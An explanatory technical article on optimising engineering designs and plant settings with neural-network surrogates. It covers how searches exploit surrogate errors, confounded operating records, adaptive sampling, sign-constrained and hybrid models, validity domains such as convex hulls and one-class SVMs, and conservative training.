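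The kind of design that the objective favours probably matters more. When the objective was the lift-to-drag ratio, thin, strongly curved airfoils had both the highest predictions and the lowest confidence. The search therefore moved towards the confidence limit, where the network's predictions are the least reliable of those allowed. The *Daedalus* problem is to minimize drag at a fixed lift, and its solution looks like an airfoil that an expert had already drawn. Sharpe and Hansman made their training shapes by blending existing airfoils and altering the results, so the solution is probably close to shapes the network had learned from.

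The comparison is imperfect because the flow conditions also differ. The Reynolds number, which describes the flow by combining speed, size and the viscosity of the air, was 10 million in the lift-to-drag task and roughly 440,000 to 630,000 in the *Daedalus* problem. Three quarters of NeuralFoil's training cases were below 3.5 million, with a median of 296,000, so the *Daedalus* conditions were much nearer the middle of the training data.

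In the short-landing task, the objective rewards a wing that loses energy quickly, which favours thick airfoils and steep angles. Under these conditions the airflow separates from the wing and is hard for any program to calculate. Without the confidence constraint, nothing kept the search near the training data. Such a constraint is therefore most valuable when the objective favours unusual designs. In the lift-to-drag task, the constraint excluded the absurd airfoils, but the predictions for the rest were still 9% too high.

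Optimisers did not exploit NeuralFoil on the *Daedalus* problem in two separate studies, but they did exploit the same network on other problems. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Sharpe and Hansman's claim that NeuralFoil is not prone to exploitation. To find out whether a surrogate is safe to search, an engineer has to test it with the objective and limits that the search will use.

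### Designs that end in a corner

Fazliani and colleagues also report two cases in which the search pushed many design parameters to the limits of their allowed ranges. The first is a blended-wing body, an aircraft whose fuselage and wings form one continuous shape. The optimisers minimised the drag predicted by a surrogate called BlendedNet and arrived at a very stubby aircraft with at least five parameters at their limits. Its drag coefficient was 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the reference design.

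A hand calculation shows that the prediction is impossible. Any wing that produces lift also produces some drag as a result, and for a flat wing the textbook minimum is

C_L² / (π · AR),

where C_L is the lift coefficient and AR is the aspect ratio, the square of the wingspan divided by the wing's area. The task required an average lift coefficient of about 0.206, and the stubby aircraft had an aspect ratio of about 1.02. The minimum is then 0.013, more than three times the total drag that the surrogate predicted.

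The researchers next required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5. The predicted drag roughly doubled to 0.006–0.007, but the search had only moved to a different corner of the design space, with at least four parameters at their bounds. The formula gives a minimum of 0.0054 at that aspect ratio, so the prediction leaves almost nothing for friction and every other source of drag. Adding a constraint to rule out one unrealistic result may only move the search to another.

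The other case is a passenger car with 20 adjustable shape parameters. Four optimisers found nearly the same car, with a predicted drag coefficient of about 0.065, compared with about 0.2 for the most streamlined production cars. Thirteen parameters were at their bounds, and the rear of the car had almost no ground clearance. When Fazliani and colleagues narrowed the allowed ranges, even more parameters reached their bounds. They could not simulate the car because the surrogate's training data came from licensed software that the benchmark does not include. The evidence that the optimisers exploited the surrogate is therefore the car's implausible shape and drag, rather than a measured error.

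When several optimisers agree, they have probably found the surrogate's true optimum, but their agreement is not evidence that the surrogate is right there, since they all searched the same network. Engineers sometimes take such agreement as reassurance. In the car task, four optimisers agreed on an implausible design. In the lift-to-drag task, four agreed to within about 1.4% on a value that was 9% too high.

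### Large changes from small inputs in a heat exchanger

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests four neural networks that predict the pressure and velocity of the fluid throughout a heat exchanger of a kind considered for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network has 102 inputs: the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. Their average errors on test data were between 1.3% and 1.5%. Roy and colleagues then searched for small sets of input changes, all within physical bounds, that would disturb the predictions most. The largest disturbances ranged from 37% to 63% across the four networks.

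Random changes of the same size rarely had such an effect. In the most sensitive network, a search that could alter three inputs changed the predicted field by at least 30% in 94.5% of cases, while random changes to three inputs did so in 1.0%.

Roy and colleagues describe the worst-case figures of 37% and 63% as differences between the network's prediction for the altered input and its prediction for the original input. The comparison is not with a true field recalculated for the altered input, so the figures may include changes that would also occur in the real fluid. The study let the inlet velocity vary over a range of about 12%. A 12% increase would raise velocities in a real heat exchanger by roughly 12% and pressure differences by roughly 26%, so part of the predicted change could be correct. This physical response is unlikely to account for a change of 63%, but the actual error is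 unknown without a new simulation.

The altered inputs may also have been more unusual than their ranges suggest. In this benchmark, the heat entering along the wall follows a smooth curve that peaks in the middle. Changing a few isolated points on that curve can produce a profile unlike any in the training data, even if every value stays within bounds. The engine search failed in the same way, by choosing permitted values in combinations the network had never learned.

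Roy and colleagues searched for the greatest disturbance, as an attacker would, rather than for low cost. Their result is still relevant to optimisation because it shows that a test error of 1.5% does little to limit what a thorough search can find.

### A planner that improved real scores

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a more favourable case from control. The program uses model predictive control with a learned model on simulated tasks such as making a humanoid figure run. It starts from actions proposed by an existing policy and adjusts them in the direction that raises the predicted reward. It also subtracts an uncertainty penalty when several value predictions disagree.

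Scores are measured in the simulated task, not in the learned model, so a plan that succeeds only in the model does not raise the score. Across 24 tasks, the mean score was 20.5% higher than with the same learned models and their original planner. If the search had mainly exploited errors in the model, scores should have fallen. This is only indirect evidence that it did not, because a score can improve even when the model's predicted rewards are too high.

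The new planner also searched much less than the original, evaluating the model 15 times for each action instead of 9,216. It adjusted each of five short plans only once, so it had little opportunity to move far from the policy's proposals. On some tasks, longer plans or more adjustments lowered the score, and Spieler and Behnke suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason. However, the original planner scored higher with a different family of learned models, whose policies were weaker.

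The uncertainty penalty made little difference in a test on four tasks with fully trained models. Removing it lowered three scores by 1% to 3%, well within the variation between runs, and raised the fourth. Spieler and Behnke attribute the small effect to those models having only small errors in their value predictions. The penalty mattered more when they used the planner during training.

### From simulators to real plants

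In all of these studies, the evidence against a design is a simulation, a physical impossibility or a visibly absurd shape. Nobody built the airfoil with crossed curves or ran the engine at the settings with predicted negative emissions. The studies show that a search can exploit a trained network, but not how often this damages equipment. The 9% gap in the lift-to-drag task also leaves out XFoil's own error in predicting a real wing. The study of the gas-fired power plant, where the first optimum at 950 MW was implausible, is closer to practice because its networks learned from operating records.

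Exploitation would be harder to recognise on a working plant. If the invented boiler's network predicted a 3% fuel saving and the boiler saved only 1%, its operators might blame the coal, the weather or a dirty furnace. They would have no second calculation for the same settings on the same day. A tube temperature above its limit would be easier to notice if that tube had a sensor.

### Warning signs

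A physically impossible prediction is the easiest sign to check and the most conclusive. Engineers can extend the check beyond negative quantities by calculating simple bounds, as with the minimum drag of the stubby aircraft. In a boiler, for example, the metal of a tube that is heating steam can't be cooler than the steam inside it. Such checks only catch errors large enough to cross the bound, so they would miss the predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 360, which was 9% too high but physically possible.

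Settings at the edge of the box are worth checking, especially when many are there at once. They do not prove exploitation, because the best settings for the real plant may also be at the edge. Narrowing the box, as Fazliani and colleagues did with the car, does not settle the question either, because if the plant really improves steadily in one direction, the search will pick settings at the edge wherever an engineer puts it. An independent simulation or a cautious measurement near the edge can distinguish the two explanations. Settings well inside the box are not necessarily safe, since the box may contain large regions without data.

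Low confidence was a reliable sign of a bad prediction in the NeuralFoil studies. It was close to zero both for the crossed airfoil and for the predicted ratios of 400 to 700. High confidence is weaker evidence of a good prediction, because the airfoils with the 9% error all had to meet the 0.90 confidence requirement. An engineer also needs to know what a confidence score measures. NeuralFoil's score depends partly on whether XFoil is likely to converge, which is related to accuracy but is not an estimate of the error in lift or drag.

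If the reference solver fails at the chosen design, the design is unverified, and engineers should not accept it based on the surrogate's prediction alone. A failure is more suspicious when the solver rarely fails. XFoil failed on 44% of the random cases used to produce NeuralFoil's training data, so one failed run is weak evidence of a problem, but failure at 92% of the points along a flight path is well above that rate. A failed XFoil run and a low NeuralFoil confidence score are not independent warnings, because the network learned its confidence partly from XFoil's failures.

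## Collecting the data and training the network

Training data can come from the plant's own records, from deliberate tests on the plant, or from a simulator. Engineers then decide which configurations to sample and how much known physics to build into the network.

### Records, tests and simulations

Plant records are the cheapest source of data, because most plants already have years of them. They reflect the real plant, including its wear, but cover only the settings that operators chose. Continuous plants are designed to run at steady state, and *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) repeats an older description of these plants' records as "data-rich but information-poor".

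Records also have faults that a network will learn. Siang and colleagues point out that a value labelled as a sensor reading may be the result of a calculation that filters or clips the signal. If the laboratory takes one sample a week, a request for hourly values still returns hourly numbers, even though only one value a week was measured. Cleaning the data with a simple threshold to remove shutdowns may also delete genuine upsets. For a boiler with a temperature limit, the hours when the tubes ran unusually hot are among the most useful, so engineers should look at those hours before applying a filter.

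In a plant test, an engineer deliberately changes a setting and records what follows. Tests show the effect of each setting directly, but they disturb production and usually cover a small range, because engineers avoid exceeding temperature limits. Engineers can run a simulator at dangerous settings and change one input while holding the rest constant, but the data will lack any effect the simulator doesn't model, such as the uneven gas flow in the invented boiler. Engineers can combine the sources, for instance by learning the general shape of the response from a simulator and using plant tests to check the most important effects.

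### How records can give the wrong sign

Operators move settings for a reason, and the reason often affects the outcome as well. Suppose that on the invented boiler more air cools the tubes, by 40 °C per unit on the scale from 0 to 1. The metal temperature T also depends on a disturbance d, such as a change in the coal, which nobody records:

T = 570 − 40(x₁ − 0.5) + d.

The operators watch the temperature. For every 6 °C above 570 °C they add 0.1 to the air supply, and they reduce it at the same rate when the tubes run cool:

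x₁ − 0.5 = (T − 570)/60.

Every record therefore lies on the line T = 570 + 60(x₁ − 0.5). In the records, more air goes with hotter tubes, at 60 °C per unit. This slope is the inverse of the operators' rule, so it would be the same whatever effect air really had.

A network trained on these records learns the wrong sign, but it still scores almost perfectly on held-out records because they come from operators following the same rule. *Optimal Causal Imputation for Control* (2017) makes the general point that a low test error doesn't mean a model has estimated a causal effect.

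The optimiser then reduces the air supply to the lowest value allowed, say 0.35, because less air saves fuel and the network predicts that it will also cool the tubes. On a day when d is 10 °C, the operators would run the boiler at an air supply of 0.60, with a metal temperature of 576 °C. The network predicts 561 °C at 0.35, but the metal would reach 586 °C, so a 6 °C margin is too small to cover the 25 °C error. Checking that 0.35 is within the range of past air settings would not reveal the error either, because the boiler has often run at that setting on days when the tubes were cool.

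If the operators follow their rule exactly, air and d always move together, and a network trained on the data cannot separate their effects, even when d is recorded. Rockwell Automation's *General Model Recommendations*, a software vendor's guide, gives an example in which the output is Input1 + 2·Input2, and Input1 is always twice Input2. The formula −2·Input1 + 8·Input2 fits the same data perfectly, with the wrong sign on the first input. The guide recommends removing one of two such inputs, which makes the model simpler but still doesn't show what either input does alone. Recording the disturbance helps when operators have sometimes responded differently to the same conditions.

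In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) describe a network, trained on past operating data from a residential building, that predicted higher room temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. The sign of this effect is wrong, even though the network fitted the training data better than the two physics-based models they compared it with. They attribute such failures to gaps in the data, which contain almost no records of heating in summer because people heat buildings in cold weather and cool them in hot weather.

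### A small test that reveals the mistake

An engineer can check the boiler network in an afternoon. On a day when the air is at 0.50 and the metal is at 570 °C, the operators agree not to adjust the air themselves while the engineer raises it to 0.55 and waits for the temperature to settle. The network predicts that the metal will warm by 3 °C, but the metal cools by 2 °C.

One step could mislead if the coal changed at the same moment. Suppose such changes and sensor noise give the measured effect of each step a standard deviation of 2 °C. The average of four independent steps then has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a result near −2 °C is five standard deviations from the network's prediction. Alternating upward and downward steps helps cancel slow drift, and choosing their times at random keeps them from tracking the disturbance. *Identifying Causal Structure in Dynamical Systems* (2020)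 similarly proposes experiments to find out which inputs of a control system influence which of its internal states.

Some plants cannot run safely or efficiently with their controllers switched off, so the engineer can change a controller's target instead. *Causality-Informed Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2023) does this for a heating furnace, varying one target between 360 and 366 °C and another between 1.5% and 2.5% while the controllers keep working. On the boiler, lowering the operators' target from 570 to 565 °C would lead them to add 0.05 to the air supply, and the metal would cool by 2 °C, as in the direct test.

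Adding the test results to the training data without extra weight would hardly change the network. If 10,000 records have a standard deviation of 0.1 in air supply, and the engineer adds 40 test readings taken 0.05 above or below the middle setting, a straight line fitted to all of them has a slope of +59.9 °C per unit, compared with +60 for the records alone. The engineer has to give the test readings much more weight, or use only them to set the effect of air and use the records to set the other effects. With the measured effect of −40 °C per unit and the day's actual reading of 576 °C at 0.60, the prediction for 0.35 becomes 586 °C, which is correct.

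### Choosing where to sample

Engineers can sample a simulator at any settings they choose. A grid requires too many runs when there are more than a few settings, so they usually spread a fixed number of points as evenly as possible. Latin hypercube sampling divides each setting's range into as many slices as there are points and places exactly one point in each slice. This covers each setting's range well but may cover combinations of settings poorly, since the points could all lie along a diagonal. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points designed to fill the whole space more evenly than random points would.

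Sampling the settings evenly puts few points near the corners of the space. With six settings, the corner where all six are in the top tenth of their range is a millionth of the space, so a thousand random points have about a 0.1% chance of including one there. Searches for the best settings often end in such corners, so it makes sense to see where the search goes and collect more data there, which is called adaptive sampling.

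Liu and Oliveira (2025), in *Simulator-based surrogate optimisation employing adaptive uncertainty-aware sampling*, test this on a jet engine turbine blade. A simulator calculates the blade's highest temperature from six inputs: the temperatures of the cooling air and the hot gas, and four heat transfer coefficients for different surfaces. The aim is to minimise that temperature. Liu and Oliveira trained a ReLU network on 1,000 Sobol points and found its exact minimum with a mixed-integer solver. They then ran the simulator at that minimum and compared the result with the network's prediction.

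If the two differed by more than 0.1%, they collected new points around the minimum, around other good solutions the solver had found, and around the ten existing samples where the network was least certain. They estimated uncertainty by repeating each prediction 100 times with neurons switched off at random and measuring how much the results varied. They then retrained the network on the enlarged dataset and searched again.

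| Round | New points | Average test error | Gap at the chosen design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.427% | 1.842% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.368% | 0.606% |
| 2 | 96 | 0.299% | 0.387% |
| 3 | 33 | 0.197% | 0.025% |

The first chosen design had an error more than four times the test average. After 429 extra points, the error there was about an eighth of the average. Liu and Oliveira report only the size of the error, so the table does not show whether the network's predictions were too low, which is what exploitation would cause. The blade is also a fairly easy case, because colder air and colder gas should always give a cooler blade, so an engineer could have guessed part of the answer.

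Their second test used 2,800 stored results, instead of a live simulator, for a reformer, which makes hydrogen-rich gas from natural gas, steam and air. The task was to maximise hydrogen while keeping nitrogen at or below 34%. Adaptive sampling used 1,158 of the stored points and predicted a hydrogen fraction of 0.3331, against 0.3320 for a network trained on all 2,800. The gap, measured here between one round's prediction and the previous round's, fell from 2.03% to 0.04%, but a network that repeats the same mistake would also pass that check. Both networks predicted nitrogen at exactly 34%, so a small error in the wrong direction would mean the actual nitrogen exceeds the limit.

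Adaptive sampling is better at correcting a network that overrates a region than one that underrates it. If the network wrongly predicts that a good region is poor, the search never goes there, and a small gap at the chosen design doesn't reveal the mistake. The samples at uncertain points are meant to reduce this risk, but Liu and Oliveira estimate uncertainty only at points they have already sampled, so a region with no samples gets no estimate. Adaptive sampling is also harder on a real plant, because collecting data near a proposed optimum means running the plant there.

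### Samples designed for the task

Engineers can also choose the first samples to suit the problem. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026) compared four training sets for the task of maximising an airfoil's ratio of lift to drag near the speed of sound, with its thickness limited to 12% of its length. Two sets held 500 random variations on a standard airfoil, one with wide ranges and the other with narrow ranges tuned by an expert. The third contained 50 existing airfoils designed for various purposes. For the fourth, they trained a generative model called DiffGeo on those 50 airfoils and used it to produce 500 new shapes, steered towards the thickness limit.

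They simulated the shapes in each set, trained a network on the results, and used the network in a gradient search to improve the standard airfoil. R² in the table measures how closely the network's predictions match simulation along the path of the search.

| Training shapes | R² along the search | Predicted ratio at the end | Simulated ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random, wide ranges | 0.33 | 6.43 | 6.62 |
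| 500 random, narrow ranges | 0.80 | 6.73 | 6.94 |
| 50 existing airfoils | 0.20 | 4.87 | 5.84 |
| 500 from DiffGeo | 0.96 | 8.26 | 7.72 |

DiffGeo's shapes led to the best airfoil, which was 11% better in simulation than the next best, but also to the only prediction that was too high, by 7%. The two random sets gave predictions about 3% too low, which is harmless for this task. The high R² is consistent with these errors because the lift-to-drag ratio rose from about 0.6 to 7.7 during the search, and an error of 0.54 at the end is small compared with that range.

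With the wide random set, the ratio rose to about 7.5 during the search and then fell back. Simulating a few designs along the path, instead of only the last one, would have found a better airfoil with little extra computation.

The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the generative model, because the four sets differ in size and in how they describe shapes, and the thickness limit steered only DiffGeo's samples. Wei and colleagues also used a simulation without friction, and present the results as a comparison of ways to choose data rather than as finished designs.

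### Hybrid models

A hybrid, or grey-box, model of a boiler tube might use the equation

T_metal = T_steam + q·R,

where q is the heat flowing into each square metre of tube and R is the resistance to heat passing from the metal into the steam. A network predicts only q from the boiler's settings. With steam at 540 °C, a heat flow of 200,000 watts per square metre and a resistance of 0.0002, the metal is at 580 °C. If the network's q is 10% wrong, the temperature is wrong by 4 °C.

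If the network can only output positive values of q, the model can never predict metal cooler than the steam it is heating. The model can still get the effect of air on q backwards, because the equation doesn't specify how air affects q. The equation can also become wrong. If scale inside the tube raises R by a quarter, the metal runs at 590 °C while the model still predicts 580 °C.

Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, note that models of this kind need considerable expertise and often lose accuracy because their equations are simplified. Vendors have sold them partly on their behaviour outside the training data. In *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC*, Martin, of Pavilion Technologies, describes a physical model modified by a neural network and claims that it extrapolates as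 far as an application requires because it is based on equations. An equation gives an answer under any conditions, but the answer's accuracy depends on how well the equation and the learned term hold under those conditions.

### Fixing the sign of an effect

In process engineering, the gain is the change in an output per unit change in an input. Engineers often know its sign from physics even when they don't know its size. Hartman's *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (2000) presented an early method for using this knowledge in training. Turner and Guiver's *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* objected that the method checks for wrong signs at only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. It warned that a wrong sign on a controlled plant would make valves close when they should open.

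Their alternative limits the gain everywhere. They start from a network whose output is bounded and use it as the slope of the model, so that the model itself is the integral of a network. In their simplest example, one unit computes

y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x.

The slope of y is tanh x + 1.1. Since tanh x lies between −1 and 1, the slope stays between 0.1 and 2.1, and y always rises with x. For a full network, *Introducing the bounded derivative network* calculates similar bounds from the weights and keeps them within chosen limits during training. Far from the data, the model continues in a straight line whose slope at least has the right sign. The paper concedes that extrapolation is usually no advantage unless engineers understand the process completely.

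Turner and Guiver worked for AspenTech, which sold a controller based on this network, and their paper gives ten reasons why neural networks should never control a plant. Their mathematical guarantee does not depend on the sales claims. *Monotonic Recurrent Bounded Derivative Neural Network* (Minin and Lang, 2009) later adapted the approach to processes that change over time. *Empirical Modeling with Globally Enforced General Constraints* (Sayyar-Rodsari, Hartman and Schweiger, 2020), a patent application from Rockwell Automation, extended it by treating training as an optimisation problem with process knowledge as constraints.

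Di Natale and colleagues corrected the wrong sign in their building model in a similar way. They passed heating and cooling power through a separate linear part of the model, where more heating always raises the predicted temperature, and used an ordinary network for the rest. The combined model was about as accurate on validation data as an unconstrained network. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) states the requirement for buildings with several zones as a set of derivatives that must be positive at all later times.

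Constraining a network to predict the correct sign of an effect does not ensure that it predicts the correct size. Suppose an engineer trains the boiler network on the misleading records but constrains it never to predict that air heats the tubes. The network then fits the records best by predicting that air has no effect. It predicts 570 °C at every air supply, so the search still cuts the air to 0.35 to save fuel. If the engineer requires a cooling effect of at least 20 °C per unit, the prediction is 573 °C, which still passes a 574 °C requirement, although the metal is at 586 °C on the bad day. The engineer can find the size of the effect only through a measurement such as the step test.

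Sign constraints are also suitable only when the sign stays the same across the whole search range. The boiler's fuel use falls as the air is reduced to 0.2, then rises as the air is reduced further. A network forced to make fuel use rise with air everywhere would wrongly predict that reducing the air below 0.2 saves more fuel, which would steer the search toward those settings.

### Physics as a penalty

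For the boiler, the penalty in physics-informed training might measure how far the predicted heat flows are from balancing at a set of chosen inputs. This partly constrains the network's predictions where there are no measurements, but training can still produce a network that violates the balance in one place if that improves the fit elsewhere.

Suppose the penalty is the average squared error in the boiler's heat balance at 1,000 points. A network with an error of 0.33% at every point gets almost the same penalty as one with an error of 0.1% at 999 points and 10% at the last, so training does not favor the first. But a search for low-cost settings could settle on the point where the second network has its 10% error. Raising the weight on the penalty shrinks such errors without ruling them out, and the penalty does not apply between the chosen points. Di Natale and colleagues note that a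 building model that only adds a physics penalty in training has no guarantee of physical consistency, whereas the linear part of their model enforces the sign for every input. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a bound on a physics-informed network's error, but that takes a separate argument after training.

A network could satisfy the heat balance exactly and still be wrong about individual tubes, because the balance fixes the total heat but not how much of it reaches each tube. For example, the network could wrongly predict that more air makes a particular tube hotter.

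## Restricting the search to settings the data support

A network is usually most reliable near the data it learned from, so engineers restrict the search to a validity domain V:

minimise cost(x, f̂(x)) subject to f̂(x) ≤ limit and x in V.

The car engine with negative emissions and the glider wing with crossed surfaces came from searches that had too loose a domain or none at all. A tighter domain makes such answers less likely, but it can also exclude good settings and make the problem harder to solve.

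### The box and the convex hull

The loosest common domain is a box, which keeps each setting between its lowest and highest recorded values. If x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th of N records, the constraint for each setting j is

minᵢ xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾.

A box is suitable when engineers have spread simulator runs evenly through it, but plant records rarely fill one. Suppose the invented boiler's operators raise the air supply and the burner tilt together, so that the air ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and the tilt is always within 0.1 of it. The records then form a diagonal band that covers only a quarter of the smallest box around them. Two large corners of the box are empty, and one contains x = (0.25, 0.85), a combination of little air and high tilt that nobody has tried. If ten settings moved in five such pairs, the records would cover about 0.1% of the box.

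The convex hull excludes those corners. It contains every weighted average of the records:

x = Σ λᵢ x⁽ⁱ⁾, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

The solver chooses the weights λᵢ along with the settings. Since the tilt is within 0.1 of the air supply in every record, it is also within 0.1 in every weighted average, so the hull fits the diagonal band exactly. The constraints are linear, but they add one variable per record, which requires a lot of computation when there are many thousands of records.

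The hull can also be too tight. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, cite an argument that with a hundred or more inputs, a new data point almost never lies inside the hull of the old ones. Restricting the search to the hull would then exclude nearly every new point, including those from ordinary operation. One remedy is to enlarge the hull to include points within a chosen distance ε of it. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) uses the same construction for learned controllers.

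### Gaps inside the hull

Suppose instead that the boiler burns two kinds of coal. With one, operators keep air and tilt near 0.2, and with the other they keep both near 0.8. The point (0.5, 0.5) is midway between the two clusters, so the hull contains it, although no records are near it.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can exclude the empty middle. It learns a boundary around the data by placing a smooth bump on some of the records and adding up the bumps:

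Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖²) ≥ ρ.

Training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. The engineer chooses both γ, which controls how narrow the bumps are, and the maximum fraction of records that may fall outside the boundary.

γ must be large enough for a threshold to exclude the gap between the boiler's two clusters. If we treat each cluster as a single point with a weight of one half, then with γ = 20 the sum is 0.50 at either cluster and 0.03 in the middle, so a threshold between those values excludes the gap. With γ = 1, the sum is 0.74 at the clusters and 0.84 in the middle, so any threshold that excludes the gap also excludes the data. But a very large γ makes the domain too restrictive, because it shrinks to small regions around individual records.

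An isolation forest is a set of decision trees, each of which repeatedly cuts the data at a random value of a random setting. A point far from the others is alone after a few cuts, while one in a dense region takes many. Zhu and Burer describe a domain, proposed by Shi and co-workers, that requires

depthₜ(x) > d for every tree t,

where the depth is the number of cuts on the way to x. Neither this domain nor the SVM's is always smaller than the hull, since both can extend slightly beyond it in places.

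Gaps in data with 20 inputs are impossible to see by eye, so Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, look for them with persistent homology, a method from topology. It links all points closer together than a distance ε and gradually increases ε. As ε grows, clusters merge and holes fill in. Clusters and holes that last over a wide range of ε are probably real features of the data. If the method finds any, the researchers restrict the search with a one-class SVM, and otherwise with the convex hull of the data.

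They tried both domains on eight two-dimensional data sets. For each data set, they trained a network on a known function, found the exact minimum of the network's output within each domain, and compared the prediction there with the function's true value.

| Shape of the data | Gap found? | Error with hull | Error with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | No | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | Yes | 3.65 | 0.01 |
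| Box | No | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with hole | Yes | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with hole | Yes | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | Yes | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | No | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The topological test can't detect a dent in the data's outline, as Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge. Following their rule would therefore mean using the hull for both the banana, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about 3.3, and the first box, where a few noisy outliers had stretched the hull. The hull's errors in these cases are two of the three largest in the table. The SVM was never noticeably worse than the hull, so these results favour using the SVM even when the test finds no gap. However, they come from problems with only two inputs, where it is easy to see whether γ is well chosen.

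Schweidtmann and colleagues also applied the method to about 10,000 records from a sulphur recovery unit in Italy, using a network with 20 inputs. The test found holes and a separate cluster in the data. The search then chose an air flow at which the network predicted an almost perfect balance of two gases. The example shows that the method can run on plant data, but they had no physical model of the unit to check whether the chosen air flow was right.

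### The hull of settings and predictions

The domains so far restrict only the settings. Zhu and Burer's extended hull also restricts the network's predictions. If y⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the recorded outcomes, including the cost, the same weights must reproduce both:

x = Σ λᵢ x⁽ⁱ⁾ and f̂(x) = Σ λᵢ y⁽ⁱ⁾, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

The sum runs over the records that met the limits. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the search cannot accept a predicted cost below the lowest cost in those records. This excludes many settings whose predicted cost is too low, but it also means that if the chosen setting really does cost less than every one of those records, its predicted cost will be too high.

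Zhu and Burer illustrate this with the true cost (x − 1.75)², four records between x = 1 and x = 3, and a straight line as a poor surrogate. When the search is restricted to the ordinary hull, it picks x = 1, where the predicted cost is 0.09 and the true cost is 0.56. With the extended hull, it picks x ≈ 1.37, where the predicted cost is 0.28 and the true cost is 0.14.

They compared four domains in 37,800 experiments, using seven difficult test functions with 2 to 10 inputs and three kinds of model, including a small neural network. The table gives the median prediction error at the chosen point for evenly spread data, as a multiple of the error when the domain was a box.

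| Test function | Hull | Isolation forest | Extended hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Griewank | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Peaks | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Powell | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qing | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Quintic | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rastrigin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The ordinary hull often helped little, as expected when evenly spread data nearly fill the box. The extended hull had the lowest error on six of the seven functions. It was better than the ordinary hull in over 60% of individual experiments, but in some it was many times worse. The isolation forest, which Shi and co-workers had earlier found to be the most accurate of six domains, was sometimes worse here than a plain box.

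In another test, the network had to learn a limit instead of the objective. The search minimised a linear function inside a sphere, and the network learned the distance from the centre. The data lay on both sides of the limit, so with five settings the ordinary hull reduced the median violation by only 10% compared with the box. The extended hull reduced it to zero. Zhu and Burer find this unsurprising because a sphere is convex. If the safe region is convex, every weighted average of safe settings is safe, whatever the network predicts. A version that included unsafe records showed the same trends. Zhu and Burer left the isolation forest out of this test because each experiment with it took hours, compared with seconds for the other domains.

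For the boiler, every setting in the convex hull of the safe records would be safe if the true temperature curve bent upwards everywhere and conditions stayed the same. If the safe region has a dent, an average of two safe settings can overheat the tubes.

### Penalties, confidence thresholds and trust regions

Engineers can also make unfamiliar settings more expensive instead of forbidding them. Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, describe penalties based on the distance from x to the nearest records, or to a lower-dimensional surface that contains the data. One simple version is

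minimise cost(x, f̂(x)) + w·d(x)²,

where d(x) is the distance to the nearest record.

The weight w is hard to choose. In the boiler example, the records stop at an air supply of 0.3, where true fuel use is 105, and the network wrongly predicts that fuel use keeps falling by 100 per unit as the air supply is reduced further. The penalised search goes 50/w beyond the last record. With w = 500 it stops at 0.2, which happens to be the true optimum. With w = 100 it goes to zero air, where true fuel use is 120, and with w = 5,000 it stops at 0.29. Adding a penalty to predicted fuel use also does not correct the predicted temperature, and a large enough predicted saving will always outweigh the penalty.

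A confidence threshold requires c(x) ≥ c_min, where c is a score that decreases with distance from the training data. The airfoil network NeuralFoil outputs such a score. For other networks, Affinita and colleagues suggest using disagreement within an ensemble, calibrated prediction intervals or the density of the training data. In designing a glider's wing, they apply the threshold only at the conditions the glider meets on its current best flight path. Applying it everywhere would reject good wings because of conditions the glider never meets, and checking only a few conditions chosen in advance could miss some that it does meet. Similarly, a boiler setting meant to last all day must meet the threshold at every load expected that day, but not at other loads.

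A trust region limits how far each step of the search can go. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* fits a simple model to the records nearest the current point, searches within the hull of those records, moves to the result, and repeats. A search visits only a narrow path through the possible settings, so high accuracy near that path is more useful than moderate accuracy everywhere. Simple local models also make each step easier to solve. In the example with two coals, such a search would stay in the cluster where it started, as long as that cluster had enough records. It would avoid the empty region between the clusters but miss a better setting in the other cluster.

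### Training the network to be pessimistic

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* changes the network instead of adding a constraint. It trains the network to give poor scores to the unfamiliar designs that a search would find. The method maximises a value, so for a cost the signs are reversed, and training minimises

½·mean_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α·(mean_D[f̂(x)] − mean_μ[f̂(x)]).

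Here D is the set of records, and μ is the set of configurations that a gradient search reaches when it starts from those records and uses the current network. The first term is the ordinary fit to the data. The second raises the predicted cost at the configurations the search reaches and lowers it at the records. Lowering it at the records keeps the network from overestimating the cost everywhere.

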